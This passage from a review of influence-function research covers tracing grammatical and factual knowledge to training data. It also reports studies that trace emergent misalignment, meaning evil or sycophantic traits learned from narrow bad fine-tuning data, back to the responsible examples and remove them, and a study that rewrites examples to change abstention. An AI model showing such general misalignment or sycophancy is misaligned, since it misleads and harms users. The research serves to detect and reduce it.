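Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the property. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", because it also matches a pronoun to its subject. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the scores identify relevant text, although that text does not always have the property itself. The hits were often close matches. For reflexives, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query.

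### Weighing the grammatical results

BM25, a keyword search, found the removed reflexive sentences every time and did much better than influence functions. But it had a large advantage on this property, because Sindlinger and colleagues built the removed set by searching for reflexive pronouns, and BM25 also searches for shared words. BM25 matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on the other properties.

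The filter for wh-island sentences had to rely on grammatical structure and was less reliable. In a check of 100 sentences, 38% of those it selected were not wh-island sentences, and it missed 38% of those that were. Some of the apparent errors in the ranking may therefore be errors in the labels. For "there" with quantifiers, the filter missed 22% of the relevant sentences, which may partly explain why the model trained on the filtered data still scored 91.3%.

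Chance also affected the choice of queries. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the reflexive sentences, 354 queries went from right to wrong, but 103 went from wrong to right. They used only one seed, and the two models started from the same parameters but saw the data in different orders, so some of the 354 losses are probably chance differences between runs. For those queries, the removed sentences may not be the correct answer. Training a second model on the full corpus in another order would have shown how many queries change without any removal.

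The choice of queries also depends on how the probabilities are compared. Adjusting for sentence length raised the K-FAC figure from 30.3% to 46.2% for reflexives and lowered it from 50.9% to 27.5% for negative polarity items, though only eight queries were left for the latter. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

A more serious concern is that high scores may indicate only resemblance to the query, not causes. Sindlinger and colleagues compared queries the model had learned from the removed sentences with queries it had not learned. The removed sentences were more common in the top ten for the learned queries under nearly every definition of learning they tried, which suggests the scores reflect what the model learned. The difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands, so many of the hits for those properties may reflect only resemblance.

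The contrast score is also hard to use in practice because a user explaining a real output seldom has a matching incorrect one. Ranking by the score for the correct sentence alone worked almost as well for "there" with quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. These figures are therefore the best case for a user who has only the model's output.

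The implementation can also change the ranking. When Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC and EK-FAC in the same way, the two methods gave almost identical rankings, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. But when they switched to Grosse and colleagues' approach, which approximates each query's gradient instead of compressing the training gradients, the correlation with the other versions fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. They used only 16 queries per property for this comparison, so these figures are uncertain.

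### Removing facts

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the question. Few of the facts had much support in the original corpus, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They restricted the test to facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences.

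For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentions both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one of them, unless that entity appears in at least 30,000 sentences, because removing all mentions of a country such as France would have changed the corpus too much.

Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on the original corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the model lost 261 facts but gained 158 others. Some gains have a systematic cause. For instance, removing the text about Warsaw makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains may be due to chance, which would also account for some of the losses.

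Most of the facts the full model had learned therefore survived the removal of their supporting sentences. The filter may have missed unusual names, and it left in many sentences about common entities. The models may also have answered partly from general patterns, which would support Chang and colleagues' explanation of their own results.

For the lost facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences from the original corpus mentioned both entities, and only 52 facts qualified there. On Wikipedia, at most 26% did. TrackStar did best. BM25 did worse, largely because of the contrast score. Subtracting BM25's score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so it ranks any sentence about France highly. BM25 improved substantially without the contrast.

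In the K-FAC rankings for Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%, including some that mentioned one or both entities.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to unit length. To see why this can favor short text, suppose that each token contributes a gradient of length 1, that the gradients of tokens naming a relevant entity point in the same direction as the query's gradient, and that all the others are perpendicular to it and to each other. A four-token fragment with one relevant token then scores $1/\sqrt4=0.5$, while a 25-token sentence with two relevant tokens scores only $2/\sqrt{2^2+23}=0.38$.

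Sindlinger and colleagues also searched only part of the corpus, scoring a random sample of five million of its roughly 146 million sentences. For grammar, they kept the proportion of removed sentences the same as in the corpus, so the top ten in the sample corresponds roughly to the top 300 in the whole corpus. For facts, they added all the removed sentences for each fact to the sample. This made those sentences about 29 times as common among the candidates as in the training data, so a search of the whole corpus would probably have found a smaller share.

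The experiment used one architecture and models much smaller than those of Grosse and colleagues, who found that influential text changes with model size. It also shows only that the removed sentences mattered as a group. Testing whether the top ten mattered more than others would require another round of retraining. *MathaMAGICal* ran a comparable test of whole groups by deleting entire formats of arithmetic text.

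### Filtering fine-tuning data by concept

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can retrain much larger models on selected parts of them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty medical advice, behaves badly in general. They mixed equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, ranked them by their influence on a trait such as "evil", and retrained on parts of the ranking. Another language model judged how strongly the retrained models' answers showed the trait.

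Ordinary influence functions may be too sensitive to the wording of a single query. One query was an answer about taking revenge that happened to mention privacy and speech laws. For this query, influence functions gave the highest rankings to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of $v^\top a$, where $a$ is the model's internal activation on the query and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept. Researchers can find $v$ by comparing activations on text with and without the concept. For the same query, its top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single example, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that the choice of behaviour to explain can change the ranking.

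Removing the top-ranked examples made models from the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B families less evil or sycophantic, and training only on the top 10% to 20% could make them worse than training on everything. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, although they call the performance comparable in their abstract. The two methods' scores were moderately correlated, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

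Since half of every dataset was harmful, any method that can tell the two halves apart would pass much of this test. The test is easier than finding a few responsible examples in ordinary data, or than the one in *f-INE*, where only 50 instructions were biased. The experiment on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, is a better check because only 2% to 3% of them are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

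The best result there came from a much simpler method, which multiplies each example's activations by the concept direction and uses no gradients. Training on the 5% of examples that it ranked as safest gave the same score of 67 for instructions and an evil score of 0.8. The simpler method took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds plus the time to fit the Hessian. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were very different from the test questions, as with mistakes in school mathematics. Influence functions were more reliable in those cases.

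### Reweighting and rewriting the selected examples

Other groups have found that removing high-scoring examples has little effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) and a July 2026 post by Lee, Rosser and colleagues, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. In both, the selected examples often had little advantage over random ones. Luo and colleagues asked whether the scores pick the wrong examples, or whether changing an example's weight is a poor way to use them.

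They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters and studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They computed EK-FAC scores for the fine-tuning examples and selected the 2.5% predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. For each group, they retrained from the same starting model with the examples either deleted or given double weight. They kept the data order fixed and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size.

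Neither change had the effect that the influence scores predicted. The effects were unstable, no better than the unmodified training run, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. A test on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result. After ordinary fine-tuning, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It scored 0.825 both when the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal were deleted and when those that supposedly discouraged it were deleted.

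Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions of the selected examples but replaced the responses. In one version, every new response declined to answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
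| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples always worked better than rewriting random ones, but the models also declined more questions they should have answered. Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect. On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues compared influence functions with eight other ways of choosing examples, including TRAK, the gradient dot product and the training loss. Influence functions had the largest lasting effect, and a close variant that ignores the sign of the score also did well.

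This is good evidence that the scores identify examples related to the behaviour. Many of the selected examples involve questions that nobody could answer, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, so they are well suited to teaching a model to abstain. But influence functions do not predict the effect of rewriting a response, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, since a new response has a new gradient. The scores predict the effect of changing an example's weight, and that prediction failed.

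Inaccurate scores may not fully explain the failure. The scores estimate the change in the log-probability of a set of model answers, but Luo and colleagues measured how often the model abstained. A small change in probability may not alter any answer. Deleting 2.5% of the examples may also have little effect if the model can learn the same behaviour from the rest. Measuring the log-probability after retraining would show whether the estimates were wrong.

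These differences may also explain why Kowal and colleagues had more success with removal. Half of the examples in their datasets taught the same bad behaviour, and they sometimes trained on only 10% of the data. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the examples in a dataset where the behaviour had many sources.
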